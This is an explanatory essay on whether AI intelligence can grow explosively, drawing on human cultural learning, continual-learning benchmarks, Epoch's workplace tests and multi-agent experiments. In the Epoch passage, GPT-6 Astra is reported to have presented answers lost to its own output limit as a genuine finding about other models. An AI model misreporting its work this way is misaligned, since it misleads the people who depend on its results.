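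The surroundings can still hold a fast mind back, as Yudkowsky accepts. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows what this implies. If a share w of the work is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest goes s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

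1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

If s is 1,000, a 50-fold gain means that w is about 2%. If waiting took up 10% of the work, the gain would be about 10-fold, and if it took up half, about 2-fold. Much of the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky is in effect about the size of w, which surely differs between mathematics and medicine. A cleverer researcher can also reduce w by choosing more informative experiments.

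Chollet's last argument is that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and end up with narrower specialities. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, likewise argues that the more people know, the harder it becomes to learn more. He makes this argument after describing how OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. Barak, by contrast, thinks science has been accelerating, because it produces better tools for doing science. For instance, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

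Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent science has not sped up, but blames badly run institutions and the fact that every newborn has to start from scratch. The second cause matters most for AI, because each generation of people has to train again, and for longer, while a company can copy a model that has already learned. Even if growing knowledge slows human science, it needn't slow machines in the same way.

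### Why did humans leave the other apes behind?

Several of Yudkowsky's replies compare people with chimpanzees. He says chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. This is evidence against Chollet only if better brains explain the difference. If Henrich's collective brain explains most of it, the comparison supports Chollet.

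Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden jump in human abilities mostly to culture. He was answering researchers who expect AI abilities to make a similar jump, which they call the sharp left turn. In most species, Pope argues, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and it passes on only its genes. Culture lets humans also pass on some of what they learn. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their successors, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This estimate treats one brain update as worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it probably is, but nobody has measured this.

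Pope argues that the human leap came from ending a waste of learning that was peculiar to evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training a model, deleting everything it learned and starting again with slightly different settings millions of times. So Pope sees no huge amount of wasted learning that AI could suddenly begin to use, and concludes that human evolution is no evidence of how suddenly AI will improve.

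Critics reply that better individual learning came first. Young apes have always had mothers to copy, and many animals pass on something besides genes. If other apes could inherit knowledge in these ways but made little use of them, something about the human learner must have changed before culture could start to accumulate. Pope partly agrees. He thinks our ancestors' brains were improving steadily, but that this mattered little until culture could store the results. Herrmann and Tomasello's experiment, in which small children beat chimpanzees only on the social tasks, suggests a compromise: the crucial change may have been an improvement in individual brains, mainly in their capacity for culture.

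Fire, language and trade could each have mattered as much, and the order of events is uncertain. Pope's advice to ignore evolution depends on our knowing why humans leapt ahead, and we don't understand that well enough. AI may also not have escaped the waste he describes. A model with fixed weights loses what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

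Pope allows that AI could advance very fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems take over most AI research or collect their own data in subjects such as bioengineering. So a reader can agree with Chollet that human ability comes mostly from culture and still expect machines to surpass people quickly.

### Chollet's later position

Since 2017 Chollet has changed his argument more than his conclusion. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The Decoder reports that in a 2025 talk he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In a more recent post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He said that raising it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, and that a ball that is already quite round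 can't get much rounder. He added that people can mostly get the advantages of machines, such as speed and perfect recall, through external tools.

In the 2017 essay, a mind was limited by its surroundings. This version adds a limit on how efficiently anything can learn, which would apply even in perfect surroundings. Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but denies that tools make up for the mind's other limits. A notebook can store 500 quantities, but its owner can think about the relations between only about seven at a time. Towell's counterexample is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes from the interactions of a great many parts at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool, and that it learned from protein structures biologists had spent decades working out. But if every AI counts as a tool that people use, no machine could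 ever be a counterexample to his claim.

Recent results on Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, are some evidence against the idea that people are close to the limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. According to an ARC Prize statement reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, it also did better than people on 96% of the levels. People are evidently not at the limit of performance on these tasks, but efficiency is harder to judge, because Chollet's ratio takes account of what a learner already knew, and Astra had absorbed far more text than anyone could read.

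### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics allows a fairer test of whether external tools make people and machines equally capable, because both can use the same tools. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check the logic. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has £1 million and five years for a project to formalise a more modern proof. In August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised Wiles's proof in 11 days.

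The agents relied heavily on human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* lists the human papers they followed and the human-built library their proof rests on, and credits two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's, for 106 adapted files. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and that earlier work by four mathematicians covers the smaller ones. He thinks the proof follows the early literature faithfully and "adds nothing" to it. Since the agents were reproducing what mathematicians already knew, Chollet could fairly credit the result to civilisation. The Navier–Stokes solution is a better example of a machine going beyond what it inherited, because the machine had no finished human proof to follow.

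But the agents' inheritance can't explain their speed, because Buzzard and his colleagues had the same papers, language and library. People gave the agents occasional advice about priorities and wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in some 13 million lines of Lean. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening. The comparison isn't exact, because Buzzard had promised to prove less of the theorem but also to add to the library and write a guide for exploring the modern proof. He also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. Even so, a gap between days and years is hard to reconcile with the idea that notebooks and computers give people most of a machine's advantages.

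Formalising a proof is more like Go than medicine. Lean checks each step mechanically, so the agents never had to wait for an experiment, and w in Amdahl's formula was close to zero. The theorem and the route to it were also settled in advance. The case is strong evidence that minds sharing a civilisation don't all have to progress at the same pace, at least in subjects like this one.

Whether the project shows what a single mind can do depends on whether we count copies of the same model as one mind. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference whether we call a system one agent or a hundred, provided that it pursues its goals coherently. This system didn't at first, as its agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by researchers at Columbia University, which kept a shared map of what they had proved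 and what they needed next. Even as copies of one model, they needed a way to share knowledge almost as much as Henrich's net-makers do.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or any direction from a researcher. One lead agent and 999 helpers used an ordinary database to divide up the work and share notes, and finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first team's. They began with a list of 60 statements to prove, which outlined the proof, and with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in proving larger ones) that the first team had proved. The second team therefore inherited mathematics written down by machines as well as by people. It was also much larger and used a newer model, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the inheritance.

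## Do AI systems keep learning once they are released?

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem passed on their results in writing, but Claude's weights were the same at the end of each run as at the start. A mathematician who had worked on such a project would probably have become better at mathematics, even if she lost her notes. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems also need to change in that way, or whether good notes and regular new versions are enough.

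### Four ways to improve after release

Suppose a law firm drafts contracts with an AI model, and a partner tells it that one client refuses any notice period shorter than 90 days. The model can use this information immediately through in-context learning, as long as the text stays in its context window. Many leading models have windows of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several long novels. When a window fills up, the software usually summarises or drops the oldest text, and the partner's information may be lost.

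The system can also save the correction as a note and load it into later conversations. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early demonstration. A model with fixed weights worked on tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated science laboratory, and updated a written memory between attempts. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points more than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes. Notes from earlier tasks also raised its score on the first attempt at a new task by 13 points.

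Other copies of the model can use a note if somebody gives them access to it. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* distinguishes system memory, which helps with tasks, from personal memory, which holds a user's preferences. The law firm would want to share the note about the notice period with all its lawyers' AI assistants, but not with a rival firm's.

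Makers also retrain their models on newer documents and sometimes on users' reactions to the previous version. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described doing this very quickly with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It could release a version, record which suggestions people accepted, and have the data for the next round of training within about two hours. Every user then benefits from what the model learned from the others. But makers are unlikely to train a general model on a detail such as one client's notice period, so most of what a system learns in one particular setting is never trained into the model this way.

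A system could instead update its own weights as it works. The firm's assistant would then remember the correction without writing it down, and might gradually learn what worries each client. Commercial chatbots rarely work like this. Two copies that have learned different things are also hard to combine, because averaging their weights can damage what each has learned. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a company could merge what all its copies learn. This would require someone to solve that problem or the copies to write their lessons down.

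| Route | What persists | For how long | Does it reach other copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Text in the window | Until the conversation ends or the software drops the text | No |
| Notes and other stored memory | Text outside the model | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Yes, if they have access |
| Retraining by the maker | The new version's weights | Until a later version replaces it | Yes, every copy of the new version |
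| Updating weights at work | One copy's changed weights | Until later learning overwrites the change | Only if someone copies or merges the weights |

### Catastrophic forgetting

The best-known obstacle to updating a model's weights after release is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases something the model learned earlier. Suppose, for example, that a café's model predicts how many minutes an order will take by adding one weight for coffee and another for toast. In the first month, every order includes both and takes ten minutes. Training starts with both weights at 0 and raises them together until each is 5. In the second month, customers order only coffee, which takes two minutes. Training lowers the coffee weight to 2 and leaves the toast weight at 5. The model now gets coffee right but predicts seven minutes for coffee with toast, which still takes ten.

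Weights of 2 for coffee and 8 for toast would make every prediction correct for both months, and training on a mixture of both months' orders would find them. Training on the second month's orders alone does not raise the toast weight to 8. Large models have the same problem because each weight contributes to many abilities. Developers can avoid much of it by mixing old examples into the new training data. This is harder for an assistant that learns from one lawyer at a time, because it would have to keep retraining on samples of everything else it has learned.

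Networks can also lose the ability to learn. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning* describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* showing that the longer a network trains on one task after another, the worse it gets at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on. Accuracy on a new pair could fall from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units to fresh starting values, so that some part of the network can always learn.

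### Why experience might be essential

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn by imitating people. They wrote that models have already used most of the best human data in mathematics, programming and science, or soon will. Imitation also passes on mistakes. A model that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits, and it could discover the error only by making predictions and checking the results.

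Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years. A health agent, for example, could track someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device and adjust its advice as long-term trends emerged. It would learn from results such as resting heart rate, whereas today's models often learn from people's opinions of their answers.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It got most of that experience in the laboratory, so it is good evidence for learning by trial and error but not for learning after release. The health agent is a better argument for learning after release, because no laboratory can simulate the next ten years of one person's life.

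Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, that the world is too complex for any agent to represent fully, offers a more general reason to keep learning. Suppose a tiny agent predicts a commuter's journey time and can store only one number. Journeys take 20 minutes in dry spells and 40 in wet ones, and every spell lasts ten days. A fixed prediction of 30 minutes is wrong by 10 minutes every day, and no other fixed number does better on average. An agent that replaces its number each evening with that day's time is wrong by 20 minutes on the first day of each spell and right on the other nine, so its average error is 2 minutes a day. The weather pattern never changes, but the agent still benefits from continued learning because it is too small to store the whole pattern.

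A bigger agent could store both numbers, check the weather and have nothing left to learn. To address this, *The World Is Bigger!* describes a setting in which an agent of any size is constrained, because it is part of the environment it has to deal with. For instance, a trading program has to predict a market that contains other programs as complex as itself, and making every program larger doesn't help.

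Another weakness of the commuter example as an argument for changing weights is that a model with fixed weights could predict the journeys equally well if it had yesterday's time in its context window. The hypothesis gives a good reason for some part of a system to keep changing, but that part could be a page of notes rather than the weights.

Sutton and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he finds the phrase "continual learning" odd, because "all learning is continual" and people used to take this for granted. He estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also think synthetic (computer-generated) training data is "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion weights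 that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That seems optimistic, because the *Nature* results show that the method preserves a network's ability to learn, which is a different problem from preserving what it has learned. The method resets units that seem useless, which could even erase something the network needs later.

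### Why context, notes and retraining might be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier at all. A model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and he thinks this can replace much of the learning people do on the job. He also pointed out that researchers have announced many barriers that disappeared as models and training runs grew. He expects someone to solve continual learning anyway, but thinks AI can do most of its economically valuable work without it. Both sides have a financial interest in the question, since Amodei's company sells models with fixed weights, while Sutton and Javed have a company betting on models that keep learning.

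Programming is a good example for his view. A new employee may need months to learn her way around a large codebase, but a model can read the relevant files at the start of every task. If rereading takes a few minutes, it matters much less that the model remembers nothing from earlier tasks. This works because programmers write down most of what matters in the code and its change history.

Retraining can also raise ability quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. But GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. Top human players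 win about 95% of runs at that setting, so retraining has not yet given models the skill that good players gain through practice.

A maker can also test each new version before releasing it, and can correct a mistake for millions of users at once. An assistant that rewrote its own weights every day might pick up a bad habit from one user without anybody noticing.

On this view, retraining supplies general skill, while notes and context supply local facts. It is less clear what supplies local skill. A lawyer who has worked with a client for five years can often tell which clause will cause trouble, though she may be unable to say how she knows. If she can't write it down, neither notes nor a long context window will pass it on, but a model doesn't need her memory if it can work out the same thing each time from five years of emails. The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by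 measuring how often models can do this.

### How much do systems improve over a series of tasks?

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether AI systems improve with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of related problems in which early experience should help later. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and the fewer it uses, the higher its score. The database has odd conventions that the agent can discover only by exploring it, such as listing prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

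The other sequences involve fixing software, estimating patients' survival, forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses, and mapping radio transmitters. The radio task has 90 scans in three stages. Five wide channels dominate at first, four narrow ones appear in the gaps between them, and in the last stage all 13 channels become active. Transmitters can stay silent for a long time, so an agent that reports only those it detects in the current scan will miss many.

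A high score late in a sequence might just mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. They subtract the second score from the first, then divide by the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

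If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The simplest systems keep the whole history in the model's context window. In the notepad version, the model rewrites its own notes at each step. A program called Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while another program, ACE, updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises its history as the history gets longer. The table shows results, with 95% confidence intervals, for some of the 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested.

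| Type of memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
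| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than software built to manage memory. The comparison with ACE supports this, because ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The results for Mem0 fit the conclusion less well. Mem0 matched the plain history in the paper, and it leads by 22.4% to 18.9% on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* site, where the figures differ slightly from the paper's.

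Gemini 3.1 Pro is generally more capable than Gemini 3 Flash, but it gained much less from experience. A test of what each model could do on its first day would not show this difference, which supports the case for assessing how systems grow as well as what they can do.

The systems often kept their early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after conditions changed separately from the gain on later problems. GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no advantage on the first problem, so nearly all its improvement came from getting used to the new conditions. Experts had judged that the survival task contained a pattern to learn, but none of the systems found it.

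We can learn little from these results about whether weights need to change, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates them. Each sequence also has only 12 to 120 problems, far fewer than an employee meets in a year. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems, with nothing newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may do considerably better. Snorkel AI and its partners are still working on a human baseline for some of the tasks, so nobody yet knows how far a gain of 25% falls short of what a person would manage.

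How much a system seems to learn also depends on how researchers order the tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) arranged some sequences so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an early task would be useful in a later one. For example, an agent might write code in the third task that it needs in the eighth. The researchers measured how much experience with earlier tasks helped on later ones, both in these controlled sequences and in naive ones, where earlier work was not guaranteed to be useful.

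The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in new lessons. On the naive sequences and on separate held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. Controlled sequences are better for comparing designs, but they probably overstate how much an agent would gain in a job where nobody has arranged the tasks. A law firm's contracts resemble one another, for example, but one rarely contains exactly what the agent needs for the next.

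Other benchmarks use longer or more open-ended work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. Based on its results, the paper calls continual learning a key challenge for current agent software. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes every task a small research project, in which an agent forms hypotheses about a machine-learning problem, runs code and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. It measures how earlier projects affect where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it does. *ContinualSkillBench* reports that stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining a collection of written skills. If that continues, better models will make note-keeping more useful, as Amodei's side would expect.

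### Would more learning on the job have helped?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee in November. One reason could be that the models can't learn on the job. Sutskever might give this explanation, since the eager 15-year-old he describes would also need time to learn the work.

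The previous round, in October, suggests a more complicated explanation. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

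Some failures look like poor judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. It might have learned to check for this after six months on the job, but a competent researcher would probably have suspected the limit even without that experience.

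Another failure is closer to a failure to learn. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put far too much information in its chart, whereas one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues say the models were generally weaker at picking up patterns from examples. The model already had the examples, so the problem was what it learned from them, and a longer memory alone would not have fixed it. Comments from an editor might have fixed it, but the model had only one attempt, so it could not use any.

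The test can't show whether on-the-job learning would have closed the gap, because it compares a model's first attempt with the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Most staff reach such a standard with help from colleagues who send back their early drafts. A fairer reading is that current models are not yet good enough to do this work unaided from the first day.

Hong and colleagues removed one of Epoch's original tasks, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

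### Which part of the system matures?

So far, the largest improvements have come from retraining. The models that became so much better at Slay the Spire in six months were new versions, and no single copy improved that much by learning. The strict claim that intelligence is the continuing learning itself fits a company's series of models better than any model a customer can use, which is strange for a view that began with the growth of one child.

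A single copy does mature a little, mostly by accumulating text. The best systems on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to them, and newer models may achieve more. They are rather like the injured doctor after she starts keeping notes. She can get better at treating her regular patients by reading her notes each morning, but she can only use what she managed to write down and still understands.

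Retraining carries over only part of that growth. When the law firm moves to a new version, the assistant may be much better at law and reasoning, and the firm can give it all the old notes, but anything the previous version had inferred about a client and never recorded is lost. Updating the assistant's weights while it works could preserve some of this, but the café model shows what such a system has to avoid, and neither Continual Learning Bench nor AgentCL has tested one yet.

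## Can AI systems add to a culture rather than only draw on it?

When the law firm's assistant leaves notes, its successor can start where it stopped. People build up a culture in much the same way, by leaving recipes and proofs for their successors. An AI system can draw on such a culture, pass it on or add to it, and the game of Go has examples of each. The first AlphaGo drew on what players already knew by learning from records of human games. A chatbot that explains a standard opening to a beginner passes that knowledge on. But AlphaGo also found strategies outside the human tradition, and according to Brinkmann and colleagues, people now play better Go because of them. A discovery therefore adds to a culture only if others can learn it and build on it.

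### Libraries or learners?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are technologies like print, libraries and markets, rather than minds. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without knowing how the product is made. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing into something people can question and rearrange. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

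The models can still be important, since print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, but nobody expects a library to mature into an intelligent agent. Farrell and colleagues think that intelligent agents act on a changing world, form theories about it and revise them in the light of evidence. Cultural technologies spread the results, and "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They argue that large models have no conception of truth or falsity, and that more data and computing power won't give them one. They accept that an artificial system could in principle have such abilities, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from having them. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restated the view in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated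 agents.

The argument describes pre-training well. If a model learns only to predict text, predicting a common mistake reduces its error just as much as predicting a truth. The argument fits later training less well. When reinforcement learning scores a model on whether its program runs or its proof passes Lean's checks, the score depends on something besides what people have written. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning only where people rate the answers, so they can treat it as one more human contribution. The Navier–Stokes solution is also hard to describe as a summary of human mathematics. And something that passes on other people's ideas can also produce its own, as a schoolteacher may.

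### Teapots and blickets

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had already compared models with children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which spreads what some people already know, from innovation, which draws new knowledge from the world. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models to solve problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. To test imitation, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, expecting the answer to be the ruler.

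| | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the useful object |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate as a small child does, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 9% on innovation, and GPT-4, released only about four months later, scored 76%, though neither model had any experience of handling physical objects.

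*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a second comparison using a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to models such as Google's LaMDA, which struggled to find the rule.

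That comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because the children chose their own tests and the models only read about them. Adults also find it harder to learn from tests they didn't run. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar machine with four objects. When the machine required a combination of objects, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right ones, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's.

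Six language models also ran their own tests. On the combination rule, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). When it succeeded, it needed about ten tests on average, and successful adults about eleven. The other models solved between 1 and 15 of the 24 trials. Their difficulty fits the evidence in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) that language-model agents tend to assume a single object is enough, a bias they share with adults but not with young children.

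Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the top human performers. But they define those performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. They tested no children, so a four-year-old might still do better than GPT-5 relative to what each knows. But GPT-5 dates from 2025 and current models are considerably stronger, which makes the old results poor evidence that language models can only imitate.

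### A strategy that outlived the machines

Working out how one machine behaves adds nothing to a culture if the finding is lost when the conversation ends. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, many groups of people kept using a machine's strategy after the machines had left. The experiment placed 1,155 participants in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were machines.

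The players made ten moves through a network, and each link gained or lost them points. A cautious player could earn up to 2,000 points by taking ten links worth 200 each. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and finish with up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). People could see only the links leading from where they were, so the early losses looked pointless. The machine players used a small neural network that learned the better strategy from 20,000 practice games in about five minutes. People had time to practise on six networks.

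In the next generation of these mixed groups, 90% of players chose to copy a machine, though nobody told them which players were machines. In each later generation, roughly 30% to 50% of players said that accepting losses was part of their strategy. They always played on new networks, so they must have learned a general method rather than one good route. The strategy still died out in six of the 15 mixed groups.

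Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery can last in a human culture if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily and can see that it works better. Pilot experiments suggested that few strategies meet all these conditions. People found simple strategies without help, and couldn't learn those that needed a long and exact sequence of moves. AlphaFold is valuable but doesn't meet all the conditions, because biologists use its predictions of protein shapes but haven't learned from it how to make such predictions themselves.

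The machines added a strategy that people partly kept but didn't build on. It was already the best strategy available, and some groups were losing it. The mixed groups led the all-human groups by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by about 229 in the last, although both estimates are imprecise.

### Can generations of machines keep improving?

Ten generations have ten times as long to learn as one, so they might do better without any help from culture. A fair test has to allow for this. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, set the following standard for G generations that each learn for T steps:

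score of generation G after its own T steps > score of one agent after G × T steps

The agents learned by reinforcement learning to predict a sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in an unknown order, or plan a short route between cities they couldn't fully see. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at first and not at all by the end. Successive generations of agents did better than a single long-lived learner on all three tasks.

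Cook and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of new generations to a weakness of long training, which is that an agent settles too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from starting fresh rather than from what a new generation inherits. On the digit task, agents that had trained with a nearly perfect demonstrator relied too much on copying and made less progress of their own.

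*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models how a population's performance over generations depends on how much its members can communicate. Language models have an advantage here because they can copy a text exactly, which would bring the copying loss in Henrich's equation close to zero. But exact copying preserves mistakes as well as discoveries, so a group also needs some way to tell them apart.

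In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small language models solved mathematics problems and added a solution to a shared store only if every other model judged it correct. The models then trained on the stored solutions. Over many rounds, each model's average score on four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, which was 2.9 to 6.5 points better than the best method Zhuang tested for improving a model in isolation.

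| Version of the system | Average score of the four models |
|---|---|
| Before any training together | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| No shared store | 49.6 |
| No updates to the weights | 45.5 |
| No checking by other models | 37.8 |

Without checking, the models ended up worse than they started. Updating the weights also mattered more than the shared store, which partly supports the view that notes alone are not enough. But the full system only narrowed the gap with single models many times larger, so a big enough model could still do as well alone.

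### TerraLingua

In these experiments, the researchers chose the task and defined success. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents must survive but can otherwise do much as they like. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They look for food, talk to their neighbours, give or steal energy and produce offspring. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps.

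Agents can also leave artefacts, which are pieces of text such as a food map or a list of rules. Another agent on the same square can read, change or destroy them. The model's weights never change, and an agent normally carries only a short note to itself from one step to the next. Anything can therefore outlast the agents only through artefacts or what they tell one another.

The researchers compared a standard version of this world with seven variations. They ran each version five times for up to 3,000 steps and measured how long the populations lasted and how many artefacts each agent made. Other language models rated each artefact's novelty and judged which earlier artefacts had influenced it, producing family trees of texts. The researchers also scored the texts' complexity from features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

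| Version | Average steps before the population died out or the run ended | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, short memory | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Artefacts that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

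The two remaining variations removed the agents' personalities and charged them energy for making artefacts.

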